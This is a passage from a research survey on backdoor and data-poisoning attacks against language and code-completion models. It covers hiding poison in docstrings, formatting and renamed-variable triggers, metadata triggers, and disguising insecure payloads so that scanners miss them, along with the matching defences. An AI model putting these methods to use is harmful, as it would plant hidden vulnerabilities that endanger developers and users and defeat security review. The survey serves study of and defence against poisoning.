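Leaving the trigger in the poisoned examples gives the strongest backdoor if nobody filters the data, but filtering removes most of its effect. SteganoBackdoor is a few points weaker before filtering and far stronger after it. In the James Bond experiment, 37 of its 50 poisoned examples survived all five filters.

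To reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% on RoBERTa, the attack needed 80 poisoned examples for sentiment, 60 for offensive language and 780 for AG News, a set of 120,000 news items in four categories. Five other attacks needed between 70 and about 20,000 examples to reach the same rate, and fewer of their triggered inputs succeeded after filtering.

### What the attacker needs to know

The poisoned sentences made for RoBERTa had an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.5% on RoBERTa but only 5.5% on BERT. Sentences made for the smaller of two Qwen1.5 models worked on both (96.3% and 97.2%) but had an ASR of only 7.9% on a Llama model. Xue and colleagues conclude that the attack works only on models that use the tokeniser it was made for, so an attacker must know the victim's tokeniser but does not need the model's weights or size.

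That condition is often easy to meet. Many companies fine-tune public models whose tokenisers anyone can download, and someone who supplies training data may know which model will be trained on it. Xue and colleagues advise companies to share such details only with those who need them.

Their experiment does not isolate the tokeniser's effect, though. The two Qwen models share a tokeniser, but they also come from the same developer and generation, and probably learned from similar data. RoBERTa and BERT differ in their training as well as their tokenisers. The failures could therefore come partly from these other differences. Training two otherwise identical models with different tokenisers would isolate that effect. Until someone does this, changing the tokeniser is an unproven defence.

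The payload in all these tests was a wrong label. Even the large language models chose from a fixed list of answers, so it is unknown whether 50 such sentences could make a model write biased prose or insecure code. Wallace and colleagues found it much harder to control what a model writes than how it classifies text.

The filtering results are also narrower than they first appear, because Xue and colleagues ran all five filters on the training examples. Several of these filters look for sentences that activate the backdoor, so it is unsurprising that they missed training examples without the trigger. The trigger does have to appear when someone uses the model, so a defender who suspects bias towards certain names could put those names into clearly negative reviews and see whether the answers change. This test requires no access to the training data, but the defender has to guess the right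 name.

None of the five filters checks whether an example's label suits its text, though such a check may be the most promising way to detect the attack. The attack starts from sentences that clearly contradict their labels, such as a harsh review marked "positive", and then replaces words one at a time. The contradiction can survive these replacements. One poisoned sentence that passed every filter complained about micromanagement and conflict but was labelled "positive". Xue and colleagues showed six doctoral students 100 sentences, including this one, without the labels, and only two of the six identified it. The researchers rightly call the test too small to support conclusions.

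## Poisoned code hidden in comments and docstrings

Programs contain text that the computer never runs. A comment is a note for human readers. In Python, it starts with a # sign, and Python skips it when running the program. A docstring is a longer note between triple quotation marks that describes a Python file or function. Python stores the docstring but does not run it, even if it contains a complete program.

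Most static analysers, which check code for flaws without running it, skip comments and docstrings. This includes Semgrep, which compares code with a list of insecure patterns. A dangerous function call inside a docstring does no harm when the program runs, so a warning about it would waste a programmer's time. But a language model for code usually trains on the whole file as text, so it can learn from insecure code that the analyser skipped.

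Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) used this gap in *TROJANPUZZLE* to poison models that suggest code while a developer types. Their 2024 revision compares three attacks, two of which hide the poisoned data in docstrings. The trigger is an ordinary programming situation, such as being about to display a web page, and the payload is an insecure suggestion at that point. Developers unknowingly set off the attack by doing their normal work, much as people activate Wallace and colleagues' backdoor by reviewing a certain film.

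### One flaw, planted three ways

The paper's main example concerns Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. Flask's function for displaying a page, `render_template`, neutralises any program code that a visitor has typed into a form. The attacker wants the model to suggest calling the underlying template engine directly instead, which skips this protection by default. A visitor can then plant code that runs in other people's browsers, a flaw known as cross-site scripting.

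SIMPLE, adapted from an attack that Schuster and colleagues published in 2021, does not hide the insecure code. The attacker collects public files that use the safe function, replaces it with the insecure call, and publishes the altered files where model developers gather training data. An existing Semgrep rule for this flaw found every poisoned file.

COVERT puts the whole altered file inside a docstring. The surrounding code has to be included because a model that saw only the insecure call there would learn to suggest it only when writing docstrings. Semgrep's rule no longer matches the call, but a full-text search of the files will still find it.

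TrojanPuzzle also uses docstrings, but leaves one revealing word out of the insecure call, which in the Flask example is "render". That word also appears near the top of most Flask programs, in the line that imports the safe function. The attacker makes several copies of each poisoned file and replaces "render" in both the import line and the insecure call with the same random word, using a different word for each copy, such as "Home" or "family".

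The model learns from these copies that the word in the import line belongs in the call. A real program has "render" in its import line, so the model copies that word and writes the complete insecure call, which none of the poisoned files contained.

The attack therefore works only if the missing word is already in the developer's file. For the Flask flaw, it nearly always is. Aghakhani and colleagues found a suitable import line in 1,319 of the 1,345 relevant files. For one database flaw, the missing piece was a pair of quotation marks, which only 93 of 249 files contained. The paper's reviewers raised this dependence as a concern.

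### What concealment cost

The experiments used CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce, in versions with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They did this for four flaws: cross-site scripting, path traversal (which lets a visitor read files outside the intended folder), unsafe loading of data files, and SQL injection (which lets a visitor tamper with a database).

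For each flaw they took 40 real files that the models had not seen, cut each one off just before the safe code, and let the model continue. An attack succeeded on a file if at least one of the first ten suggestions, or of the first fifty, contained the intended flaw:

| Attack | Insecure code in the poisoned files | 350M model, ten suggestions | 350M model, fifty suggestions | 2.7B model, ten suggestions |
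|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | In the running code | 41.88% | 56.88% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | In a docstring | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | In a docstring, with a word missing | 20.42% | 38.54% | 18.54% |

These are averages over the four flaws and three epochs of fine-tuning. The models were tested after each epoch, for a total of 480 tests per attack. When the smaller model generated ten suggestions per test, SIMPLE succeeded in 201 of the 480 tests, COVERT in 198 and TrojanPuzzle in 98.

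The scoring favours the attacker, because a developer is unlikely to read ten suggestions, let alone fifty, and the researchers reported the best result from three settings for the randomness of the output. But before fine-tuning, the smaller model wrote these flaws for an average of only 3.75% of the files with ten suggestions and 5.6% with fifty, so the poison accounts for most of the effect.

Hiding the code in a docstring barely lowered the success rate in this experiment, while leaving out a word halved it. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the drop to TrojanPuzzle being harder to learn. SIMPLE and COVERT show the model the exact text it should produce, but TrojanPuzzle shows only a pattern of substitution, so the model has to recognise the situation, find the right word elsewhere in the file and put it in the right place. The gap narrows with fifty suggestions, which suggests that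 in many files the model had learned the pattern but followed it only occasionally.

Adding clean data did little to weaken the attack. When the researchers doubled the fine-tuning set but kept the same 160 poisoned files, the rates for ten suggestions were 36.25%, 34.79% and 20.0%. This fits evidence from larger language models that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

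The attacks also seem to have worked better when the insecure code was already more common. All three were least successful with the Flask flaw, whose insecure call appeared only seven times in the 18,310 public repositories the researchers had collected. They worked much better with path traversal, whose insecure function appeared 504 times.

The owner of a poisoned model would probably not notice the poisoning from ordinary tests. The smaller poisoned models predicted clean code about as well as clean models did. After three epochs, with fifty attempts at each of the 164 programming exercises in HumanEval, they solved an average of 14.63%, compared with 17.68% for a clean model, a difference of five exercises. The larger poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one.

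A later rerun found a different effect of concealment on attack success. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the three attacks for the Flask flaw, again with 160 poisoned files out of 80,000 and the 350-million-parameter model, but added an explicit trigger phrase in a comment. Over 120 tests, SIMPLE succeeded in 65, COVERT in 27 and TrojanPuzzle in 34.

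In the rerun, putting the poison in docstrings cut the number of successes by more than half, and leaving out a word did not lower it further. The two experiments differ in their trigger, their files and the number of flaws, and neither isolates the cause. A model could well have trouble applying to running code what it saw only inside docstrings, particularly when the code is rare. The claim that poison can be hidden in docstrings without making the attack less successful therefore rests on one set of averages.

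### Taking the comments out

The obvious defence is to delete comments and docstrings before training. Like clearing the lowest bits of an image, this destroys the hidden material even if nobody has found it. Yan and colleagues (2024) point out that COVERT and TrojanPuzzle have no poisoned data left if the victim trains on code alone.

The cleaning tool has to parse the programming language. In Python, deleting only the lines that begin with # leaves every docstring in place, and deleting all text between triple quotation marks will damage programs that use such text as data, for example to store a database query.

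The usual argument against deleting comments is that they make code models better. Aghakhani and colleagues cite earlier industrial and academic work for this but do not measure how deleting comments would affect a model's performance. The argument is plausible because developers often describe what they want in English and expect the model to write it, and docstrings supply many examples of a description next to the code that fits it. HumanEval tests this skill by giving the model a function's name and description and asking it to write the rest.

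A defender may be able to delete only suspicious comments instead of all of them. An ordinary docstring is prose, perhaps with a few lines of example code, whereas COVERT and TrojanPuzzle put an entire program there. A cleaning tool could try to parse each docstring as code and delete any that are whole programs. It could also extract the code and scan it with Semgrep, which should detect COVERT but would miss TrojanPuzzle, whose insecure call is incomplete. Neither paper tests selective cleaning, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

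Defenders could also search for near-identical files, because TrojanPuzzle depends on several copies that differ in only a few words. But Aghakhani and colleagues expect that an attacker could make the copies less alike.

### Scanning what the model writes

TrojanPuzzle conceals a word in the training data, but the attack works only if that word appears in the suggestion. A developer who runs Semgrep on the finished program will then see the complete insecure call. In the 2024 rerun by Yan and colleagues, static analysers and GPT-4 detected every insecure suggestion that the three attacks produced.

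The payload need not be a security flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model so that it recommends the company's own software libraries over a rival's. Such code is safe, so there is no flaw for a security scanner to report.

Attackers can instead disguise the payload itself. CodeBreaker, the attack introduced in the 2024 paper, uses a language model to rewrite the insecure code until vulnerability scanners no longer detect it but it still works. The attacker puts this code in the executable part of the program, so deleting comments does not remove it.

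With the same trigger phrase and the same Flask flaw, the version designed to pass static analysers succeeded in 66 of 120 tests, and the version designed to pass GPT-4 in 62. SIMPLE had succeeded in 65, so disguising the code barely changed the success rate. The paper reports that the scanners missed all of these suggestions, but this is largely because the researchers had kept only rewritten code that the scanners missed. A scanner not used in that selection would be a better test.

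Newer language models provide one. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, used CodeBreaker's method to make 300 samples covering 15 kinds of flaw. Half had a disguise against static analysers and half against GPT-4. The models had to find the flaws without being told what to look for:

| Model | Code disguised against static analysers | Code disguised against GPT-4 |
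|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 12.00% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 94.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 88.67% |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 recognised at least 98% of both sets when asked about the flaw by name. A disguise that worked in 2024 may therefore fail against current review tools, even though the poisoned model is unchanged.

The attacker can also update the disguise. The 2026 researchers repeated the procedure with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4 and obtained code that they say evades GPT-5. Their evidence is a single example with ambiguous results. GPT-5.6 Sol identified what the code did but did not classify it as a confirmed vulnerability. GPT-5 mini flagged the code for passing untrusted input to the template engine, much as GPT-5 had flagged the undisguised original. The researchers count this as naming the wrong flaw, but a developer who read the warning would still have looked at the right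 line.

Scanning suggestions also has the usual limits of static analysis. A function that reads files is dangerous only if an attacker can choose the file name, and a short suggestion may not show where the name comes from. The rest of the program often does, so scanning the whole file after the developer accepts a suggestion gives the scanner more context.

### When the trigger lacks the missing word

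TrojanPuzzle can only copy a word already in the developer's file. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2025) removed this restriction by teaching the model to translate one word into another.

A language model represents each token t as a list of numbers, φ(t), called its embedding. Suppose the trigger is a licence notice that contains "txt", and the word missing from the insecure call is "file". The attacker computes the step from the first word to the second:

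d = φ("file") − φ("txt")

The same step, taken from any other token, defines a mapping:

M(t) = the token whose embedding lies closest to φ(t) + d

Each poisoned file has a random token t in the licence notice and the mapped token M(t) in the insecure call. The paper's example pairs "tab" with "base". If the model learns the mapping, it will turn "txt" in the genuine notice into "file", even though the poisoned files never contained that pair. TrojanPuzzle is the special case in which d is zero and every token maps to itself.

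In this attack, the insecure code is in the running program, with a made-up name in place of the real one. Semgrep matches function names and their arguments, so it found none of the altered calls. It flagged 80 of the files, but these were all copies of one file that contained another suspicious line. Deleting comments would leave the altered calls in the data but remove the licence notice, from which the model is supposed to learn the mapping between the two names. That should disable this version of the attack, though the paper does not test it.

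Rubel and colleagues measured the share of all suggestions that were insecure, which is a stricter test than one success in ten. The table gives this share with the trigger and, in brackets, without it:

| Flaw | 350M model | 2B model | 6B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 64% (7%) | 77% (7%) | 73% (6%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 57% (5%) | 69% (9%) | 13% (12%) |
| Unsafe loading of data files | 41% (5%) | 14% (3%) | 12% (1%) |
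| Unchecked security certificates | 17% (5%) | 15% (4%) | 22% (11%) |
| Weak password hashing | 1% (1%) | 1% (1%) | 0% (1%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% (1%) | 1% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

An attacker can try this attack with any trigger and any flaw, but path traversal was the only flaw for which it worked on all three models. It also needed 2% of the fine-tuning set to be poisoned, ten times the rate in the TrojanPuzzle experiments.

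Rubel and colleagues also tried the simpler copying attack at 0.2%. For path traversal, the smallest model gave at least one insecure suggestion out of ten for 35% of files with the trigger and 36% of files without it. For a model trained on clean data, the figures were 15% with the trigger and 18% without. The poisoning made the model less safe whether or not the licence notice was present, so it did not create a backdoor triggered by the notice.

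Another of their tests helps explain why these attacks so often fall short. They put random words in the trigger of models poisoned with the copying attack and checked whether the models copied them into the code. In the password-hashing case, the 2-billion-parameter model did so in 70% of its suggestions, but with the real trigger it produced the intended flaw in only 2%. The attacker wanted it to copy only the "20" from "2023" in a copyright notice and use it as the number of hashing rounds, which would be dangerously low, but the model tended to write "2023" instead. It had learned to copy, but its earlier training interfered with this particular payload.

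The two groups got different results when they tried to repair a poisoned model. Both used fine-pruning, which removes rarely active neurons and then retrains the model on clean files. In the path-traversal experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues, TrojanPuzzle still succeeded on 25% of the files after ten epochs of retraining, down from 55%. Rubel and colleagues reduced the success of their copying attack on the same flaw from 66% of suggestions to 12%, about the same rate as without the trigger.

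They retrained on 3 gigabytes of code, while the earlier group used 10,000 files, which may explain some of the difference. The defence also depends on clean retraining data. When Aghakhani and colleagues put ten poisoned files into their 10,000, three epochs of retraining did not change TrojanPuzzle's success rate.

### Evidence from newer models

CodeGen dates from 2022, and the models that developers use now are far more capable. The closest to a replication is a 2026 study by Yan and colleagues, who rebuilt the SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker attacks on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, mostly in 7-billion-parameter versions. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. They were testing a detector, so they do not report how often COVERT or TrojanPuzzle produced insecure suggestions. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports high success rates on Qwen2.5-Coder,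 but its trigger is code formatting.

The detector, CodeScan, needs neither the trigger nor the training data. It adds the same token to the end of 20 ordinary unfinished programs and lets the model continue each one. If the continuations share a structure, GPT-5 mini checks that structure for a flaw the defender named in advance. The scan then moves on to the next token in the vocabulary. CodeScan relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the planted code once it has the first token, even without the trigger.

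CodeScan recovered the planted flaw from 81 of 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models and raised a false alarm on 2 of 27 clean ones. But a defender would miss a flaw they did not think to ask about.

Its TrojanPuzzle results are also direct evidence of how that attack works. For the Flask flaw, the poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 models generated the insecure call with a gap where "render" should have been, because the detector's prompts lacked the trigger that supplies the word. CodeLlama filled the gap correctly without the trigger. Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned enough about ordinary code to predict the word.

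## Whitespace, formatting and equivalent rewrites of code as triggers

Programmers can write the same program in many ways. A computer treats the versions alike, but a language model reads the text, so an attacker can use any difference between them as a trigger. Here is a small Python function that adds up a list of prices:

```python
def add_up(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
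    return total
```

The table shows four ways to alter code without changing its result, starting with the one that adds most to the program. A formatter, such as Black or Yapf, rearranges the spaces and line breaks in code to fit a fixed standard.

| Change | In this function | What notices or undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Insert dead code, which never takes effect | Add the line `if 1 < 0: print("never")` | Most reviewers, and code checkers that flag conditions with a constant answer |
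| Rename a variable | `total` becomes `amount` | A tool that renames every local variable to v1, v2 and so on |
| Replace a construct with an equivalent one | `total += p` becomes `total = total + p` | A rewriting tool with a rule for this pair; a formatter leaves it alone |
| Change only the layout | `total = 0` becomes `total=0`, and indents shrink from four spaces to two | A formatter |

### Dead code and renamed variables

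Early code triggers were bulky. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) trained models to guess a function's name from its body. Their "fixed" trigger was the same dead `if` statement in every poisoned function. Their "grammatical" trigger was dead code randomly assembled for each function from an `if` or a `while`, a condition that can never hold, and a statement that prints a message or raises an error.

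With 1% of the training set poisoned, the models gave the attacker's chosen name for 93.6% to 99.9% of triggered functions. The random dead code worked almost as well as the fixed statement, so the models had learned to recognise a kind of statement as well as an exact text. A payload that depended on the right answer was harder to plant. When the attacker wanted the models to put "new" in front of the correct name, the attack success rate was below 30% with 5% of the training set poisoned and below 70% with 10%.

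A compiler can delete dead code only if it determines that the code never runs. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that even at its highest optimisation setting, Clang, a widely used compiler, cannot determine that the sine of a number is never less than −2.

One of their models took only a program's syntax tree as input. The tree records the statements and how they nest but not the spacing, so a layout trigger could not have affected that model.

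Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, renamed variables instead of adding statements. They trained a small separate model on clean data. To poison a program, they blanked out its variable names and calculated which new names would push the small model towards the attacker's answer. Each program therefore got its own set of names, and the victim's model learned what those names had in common.

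They poisoned 5% of the training set and ran Spectral Signatures, the outlier test also used on images. The test deleted as many examples as the attacker had poisoned, so deleting at random would have caught about 5% of the poison. In a task where models describe what a function does, it caught 94.7% of the examples with fixed dead code, 95.0% of those with random dead code and 1.4% of those with renamed variables. In a task where models guess function names, it caught 29.8% of the examples with renamed variables.

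Three people also searched for the poisoned examples. They found all or most of the dead code but only 4.45% of the renamed programs, even though they spent at least about twice as long looking for the renamed programs.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* that a defender can undo this trigger by giving all variables standard names. This suits a model that only classifies code, but a model that writes code would learn to use the meaningless names too, which few developers would accept.

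### Equivalent constructs

Ye and colleagues also developed an attack that rewrites code using equivalent patterns, without adding dead code or having to rename anything. They grouped 25 patterns in C, C++ and Java into nine families, and the patterns within each family do the same job. For example, a counter can be increased with `i++` or `i = i + 1`, and a loop can have its stopping condition in its first line or inside its body. The attacker picks a rare pattern from one family and uses it throughout each poisoned program.

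The trigger pattern has to be rare in clean training data because every clean example that contains it trains the model to respond to it normally. In one experiment, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell below 50% once 60% of the clean examples contained the pattern.

With 5% of the training set poisoned, ASR on CodeBERT (125 million parameters) ranged from 93.2% for detecting flaws to 99.7% for repairing bugs, and scores on clean inputs fell by at most 1.2 points. With 1% poisoned, ASR was between 70.5% and 97.7%, compared with 90.6% to 100% for dead-code triggers. The subtler trigger therefore generally needs more poisoned data. The larger StarCoder (3 billion parameters) was also vulnerable when 10% of the data was poisoned.

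The flaw-detection result probably overstates how well the attack works. The trigger is meant to make the model call a faulty program sound, but the clean model judged only 63.6% of programs correctly, so it presumably made that mistake fairly often without a trigger.

Two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds looked for poisoned examples, and each group decided by majority vote. The groups found 42% and 50% of the equivalent rewrites, 50% and 67% of the examples with a fixed string added to names, and 92% and 100% of those with dead code. If the sets each had 12 poisoned examples, which would fit these percentages, the groups missed only one or two more rewrites than renamed examples. Both kinds were clearly harder to spot than dead code.

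Ye and colleagues then tested whether a defender could remove the trigger by imposing one way of writing a construct on all the code. The trigger was a `for` loop with an empty first line and its stopping test in the body:

| Pattern imposed | ASR, 5% of the training set poisoned |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| Another pattern from the trigger's family | 7.2% |
| A pattern from a different family | 89.0% |
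| The trigger itself | 99.2% |

Standardising the right family therefore works, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to standardise every family. Standardising only some may not be enough, because an attacker can combine two patterns. In one such backdoor, removing the weaker pattern lowered the average attack success rate only from 82.4% to 79.5%.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the finding that common patterns make poor triggers. If every training example contained the pattern, the model couldn't use it to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. The figure makes more sense as a warning that, once a model has the backdoor, a tool that imposes the trigger on the model's inputs will activate the backdoor for everyone.

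A language model can standardise code without a list of families. Ye and colleagues had ten models rewrite 100 poisoned examples from each attack, which destroyed 93% to 100% of the dead-code triggers but only 48% to 77% of the equivalent constructs. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Rewriting millions of files this way would be expensive.

### Comments compared with changes to the code

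A controlled comparison published in July 2026 tested three comment triggers and five structural triggers in the same model, CodeGen with 350 million parameters. The structural triggers were a renamed variable, a renamed function, a number written as a sum, and two kinds of dead code. The researchers count 61 model variants, but the groups they list add up to 51.

With 5% of the training set poisoned, ASR averaged 90.7% for the comments and 31.0% for the structural triggers. Part of this gap arose because one model had to learn five structural triggers from the same number of poisoned examples that another model had for three comments. Structural triggers planted one at a time still averaged only 52.1%. The model with five structural triggers also produced a payload on 17.5% of clean inputs, compared with 2.0% for the comment model, so its owner would be more likely to notice the backdoor.

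Models trained on a single structural trigger often responded to others they had never seen. One had learned to respond to a number written as a sum, such as `(1+1)` for 2. It produced a payload for 45% of inputs with that trigger and for 45% to 49% of inputs with the other four. The researchers conclude that it had learned to detect unusual code in general. But they give no false alarm rate for the single-trigger models, and a model that produced a payload for nearly half of all functions, with or without a trigger, would give the same figures. They also report two different ASRs for the renamed function, 55.5% in one table and 5% in another.

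Ye and colleagues got much higher success rates from structural triggers, probably in part because they changed every matching construct in a program. Most triggers in the July comparison changed a single line or name.

Code triggers can also work on current reasoning models. Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), in *AKRASIA*, tested six of these models and report an average attack success rate of up to 99.34%. But their attacker explains the trigger in the prompt instead of planting it in training, so the attack is not a backdoor in the sense used here.

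### A trigger that the developer's tools supply

In most of these attacks, someone has to put the trigger into the code. In *Poison with Style*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, the developer's own formatter adds it. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. When a developer whose editor formats code with Yapf asks the model to complete a function, the unfinished file is already in Yapf's style, which triggers the model to write insecure code.

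Such a trigger could reach many developers. Among the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, excluding those without code or closed to contributions, 68% explicitly require contributors to follow a code style. That figure covers all styles, not only Yapf, the trigger in the main experiments.

The attacker trains the model in two rounds. In the first, the model completes about 100,000 public Python files, each formatted in one of five styles, and learns to tell the styles apart. In the second, it trains on thousands of programs, half of them poisoned. The poisoned programs are in the trigger style and have insecure completions, while the rest are unformatted and have secure ones. Half is a far larger share than an outsider could add to someone else's training data.

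It is unclear whether an attacker could plant the backdoor without controlling the training. When the researchers mixed both sets into a single training round, a model with 7 billion parameters behaved like the original. But nearly all its scores matched the original's to the decimal, which is odd after training on more than 100,000 programs and may mean the test went wrong. Skipping the first round weakened the attack less. On real scripts, the attack success rate for unchecked input fell from 90.9% to 87.7%.

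The researchers planted five kinds of flaw, each in a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The table gives the share of completions with the flaw when the code was in Yapf's style and, in brackets, when it was unformatted:

| Flaw | Generated programs like those in training | Real scripts for related tasks | Random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 94.9% (3.2%) | 90.9% (5.8%) | 46.8% (1.4%) |
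| Path traversal | 87.6% (12.8%) | 64.8% (5.4%) | 29.8% (0.0%) |
| Command injection (a visitor can run system commands) | 93.0% (24.4%) | 80.9% (3.6%) | 30.8% (0.4%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% (17.7%) | 95.2% (9.5%) | 83.2% (0.6%) |
| SQL injection | 67.2% (25.3%) | 35.3% (1.1%) | 1.0% (0.0%) |

The paper's main figure, 95%, therefore comes from programs much like the training data. The low rates on random scripts are partly to be expected, because a script that doesn't use a database has few places for SQL injection.

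Some flaws in unformatted code are ordinary mistakes. The original model wrote path traversal flaws in 29.3% of the unformatted programs it generated, compared with 12.8% for the poisoned model. A buyer who tested only unformatted code could conclude that the poisoned model was safer.

The attack also worked on three other models. Its success rate on the generated programs was 71.7% to 95.4% for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), 27.5% to 82.5% for a DeepSeek model (14 billion), and 72.4% to 97.6% for CodeQwen1.5 (7 billion).

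Ordinary performance fell further than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5% on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. In the paper's results, the HumanEval score fell from 85.4% to between 73.8% and 82.9%, an average loss of 6.0 percentage points. The MBPP score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%, an average loss of 7.6 points. Someone who compared the model with the original might well notice the drop, although a small loss is common after fine-tuning.

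### The defences tested

The researchers added instructions to the prompt asking for secure code, which changed ASR by no more than 0.4 points. They also tried SVEN, a method that tunes a model's prompt to favour secure code. SVEN cut ASR to about 20%, but largely by breaking the output. The share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

They tested two kinds of retraining, but only on the 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on 8,000 secure programs left ASR between 60.2% and 97.8%, depending on the flaw. BEEAR, which trains a model to behave safely even when its internal activity is disturbed, left ASR between 57.8% and 93.4%. They write that ASR stayed above 80% for every flaw after BEEAR, but they report 57.8% for SQL injection.

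CodeShield, a code scanner from Meta, missed every case of unchecked input, path traversal and cross-site scripting, and caught about 74% of the command injections. The paper presents this as evidence of stealth, but the researchers counted an attack as successful only if another scanner, CodeQL, flagged the code. A developer who ran CodeQL with the same rules on the finished program would therefore have caught every successful attack in these experiments.

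The model's full output contains another clue. During training, each answer began with a sentence stating whether the code was in the trigger style, followed by the code between two tags. The editor shows the developer only the code, but anyone who reads the full output of a model trained this way should see a remark about formatting before each completion. The remark is harmless in itself but strange enough to investigate.

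### Does reformatting remove the trigger?

A formatter should remove arbitrary whitespace triggers, such as spaces at the end of a line, tabs, or two spaces where one would do. None of the studies discussed here tests such a trigger, either as an attack or against a formatter. Ye and colleagues reject these triggers as too fragile because formatters routinely correct them, but don't measure this. A model could probably learn one, since the tokenisers of code models generally preserve spaces.

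Formatters also have limits. They have to leave most text inside strings alone, because changing it could change what the program does. They also keep some of the author's formatting choices. For example, Black leaves a list spread over several lines if its last item is followed by a comma. Many formatters reject code they cannot parse, which is a problem for a completion tool that receives half-written functions.

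If the trigger is a standard formatting style, reformatting code can add the trigger, just as recompressing images can when compression is the trigger. A company that cleaned every prompt with Yapf would put a Yapf trigger into all of them. Switching to Black might help, but the researchers didn't test it. They compared Yapf's style only with unformatted code, so the experiments don't show whether the model responds specifically to Yapf or to any tidy code.

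The trigger also seems to tolerate small changes in formatting. When the researchers changed up to five of Yapf's settings, ASR for unchecked input on the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from about 97% to about 91%. When they also trained the model on slightly altered styles, ASR stayed above 98%. A defender therefore cannot rely on adjusting a few settings to avoid the backdoor.

They also trained backdoors with each of the other four styles as the trigger. With Black, ASR on generated programs was 56.2% to 88.5%. But command injection also appeared in 48.4% of the completions for unformatted code, compared with 24.4% when Yapf was the trigger. The researchers attribute Yapf's better results to its style being the most distinctive of the five. Ordinary code often looks much like Black's output, which would make Black a less precise trigger.

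### Defending without knowing the style

A company that trains its own model can first format every file in one style. Whatever style the attacker chose then no longer distinguishes the poisoned examples, except through details that the formatter preserves. The insecure code remains in the data, though, and the model may still learn to write it occasionally.

Someone who downloads a finished model can't use that option. In its closest test to this situation, *Poison with Style* fine-tuned a poisoned model on about 8,000 secure programs in all five styles. ASR for unchecked input fell from 97.6% to 88.6%, but the share of insecure completions for unformatted code rose from 2.8% to 20.5%. The results for command injection are identical to those from the earlier fine-tuning test, so one set may be a copying error.

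A user can still look for the backdoor by varying only the layout. For example, they could take 40 unfinished programs that handle file paths, save each one unformatted and in five common styles, have the model complete all 240 versions, and scan the results with CodeQL. At the rates measured on real scripts, a path traversal backdoor would produce about 26 insecure completions in the trigger style and about 2 in the unformatted versions. Since the programs are otherwise the same, a gap that large would have to come from the layout. For a SQL injection backdoor, the expected counts are about 14 and fewer than 1.

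The test programs have to be ones where the flaw could occur, because random scripts would reveal almost nothing about SQL injection. The test would also miss a trigger style unlike any of those tried. But a company mainly needs to know whether its own style is a trigger, and it can test that directly.

Another approach is to choose a style at random for each prompt and convert the finished code back. Suppose one style in five is the trigger, with an attack success rate of 94.9%, and the other four behave like unformatted code, with 3.2% insecure completions. The overall rate of insecure completions would then be (94.9 + 4 × 3.2)/5, or about 22%. That is much better than 94.9% for a company that uses the trigger style, but worse than 3.2% for one that doesn't. The other styles may also activate the backdoor, which would reduce the benefit.

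Scanning the finished code doesn't require knowing the style, but it may fail if the attacker also disguises the payload, as CodeBreaker does.

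## Metadata, input length and other signals outside the content

In *Poison with Style*, an ordinary code formatter supplied the trigger. Other software routinely attaches dates, names and places to files and messages, and an attacker may be able to use these as triggers too. Such metadata is information about an input rather than part of its content. Examples include the camera settings stored with a photograph, a file's name, the date of a message, the licence notice at the top of a program and the name of the repository it comes from.

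A file can contain a lot of metadata. *The Metadata Anonymization Toolkit* (2012), which describes a tool for removing it, gives the example of a picture with two modification dates nearly three years apart, the name of the editing program and operating system, and a thumbnail with its own metadata. Metadata is also easy to forge. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes an attacker who passes off an old disaster as a current one by changing a photograph's capture date, without altering the picture itself.

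### The field has to reach the model

Metadata can trigger a backdoor only if the software around the model passes it on. Let c be the content of an input, m its metadata, and g(c, m) what the model receives. If

g(c, m) = g(c, m′) for all m and m′

then the model receives the same input whatever the metadata is, and no training can make it respond to the difference.

Almost no metadata field can act as a trigger for an image classifier that receives only pixels. The software decodes the file into a grid of numbers and discards fields such as the camera model and capture date. The orientation field is a possible exception, because some programs use it to rotate the picture before passing it to the model. The model then receives the rotated picture, but not the field itself.

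A code model usually receives the whole file as text, including any header. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) used such headers to aim an attack at one project's developers. One target was a music-downloading tool whose files all begin with a comment naming the repository. The attacker fine-tuned a completion model based on GPT-2 to suggest ECB, an insecure encryption mode, in files with that comment. The model's confidence in ECB rose from 3.8% to 100% in the target's code and fell from 5.6% to 0% in other code, although the latter test covered only four files. In a larger test, an attack of this kind made ECB the top suggestion 73% of the time in the targeted repository and almost never in others.

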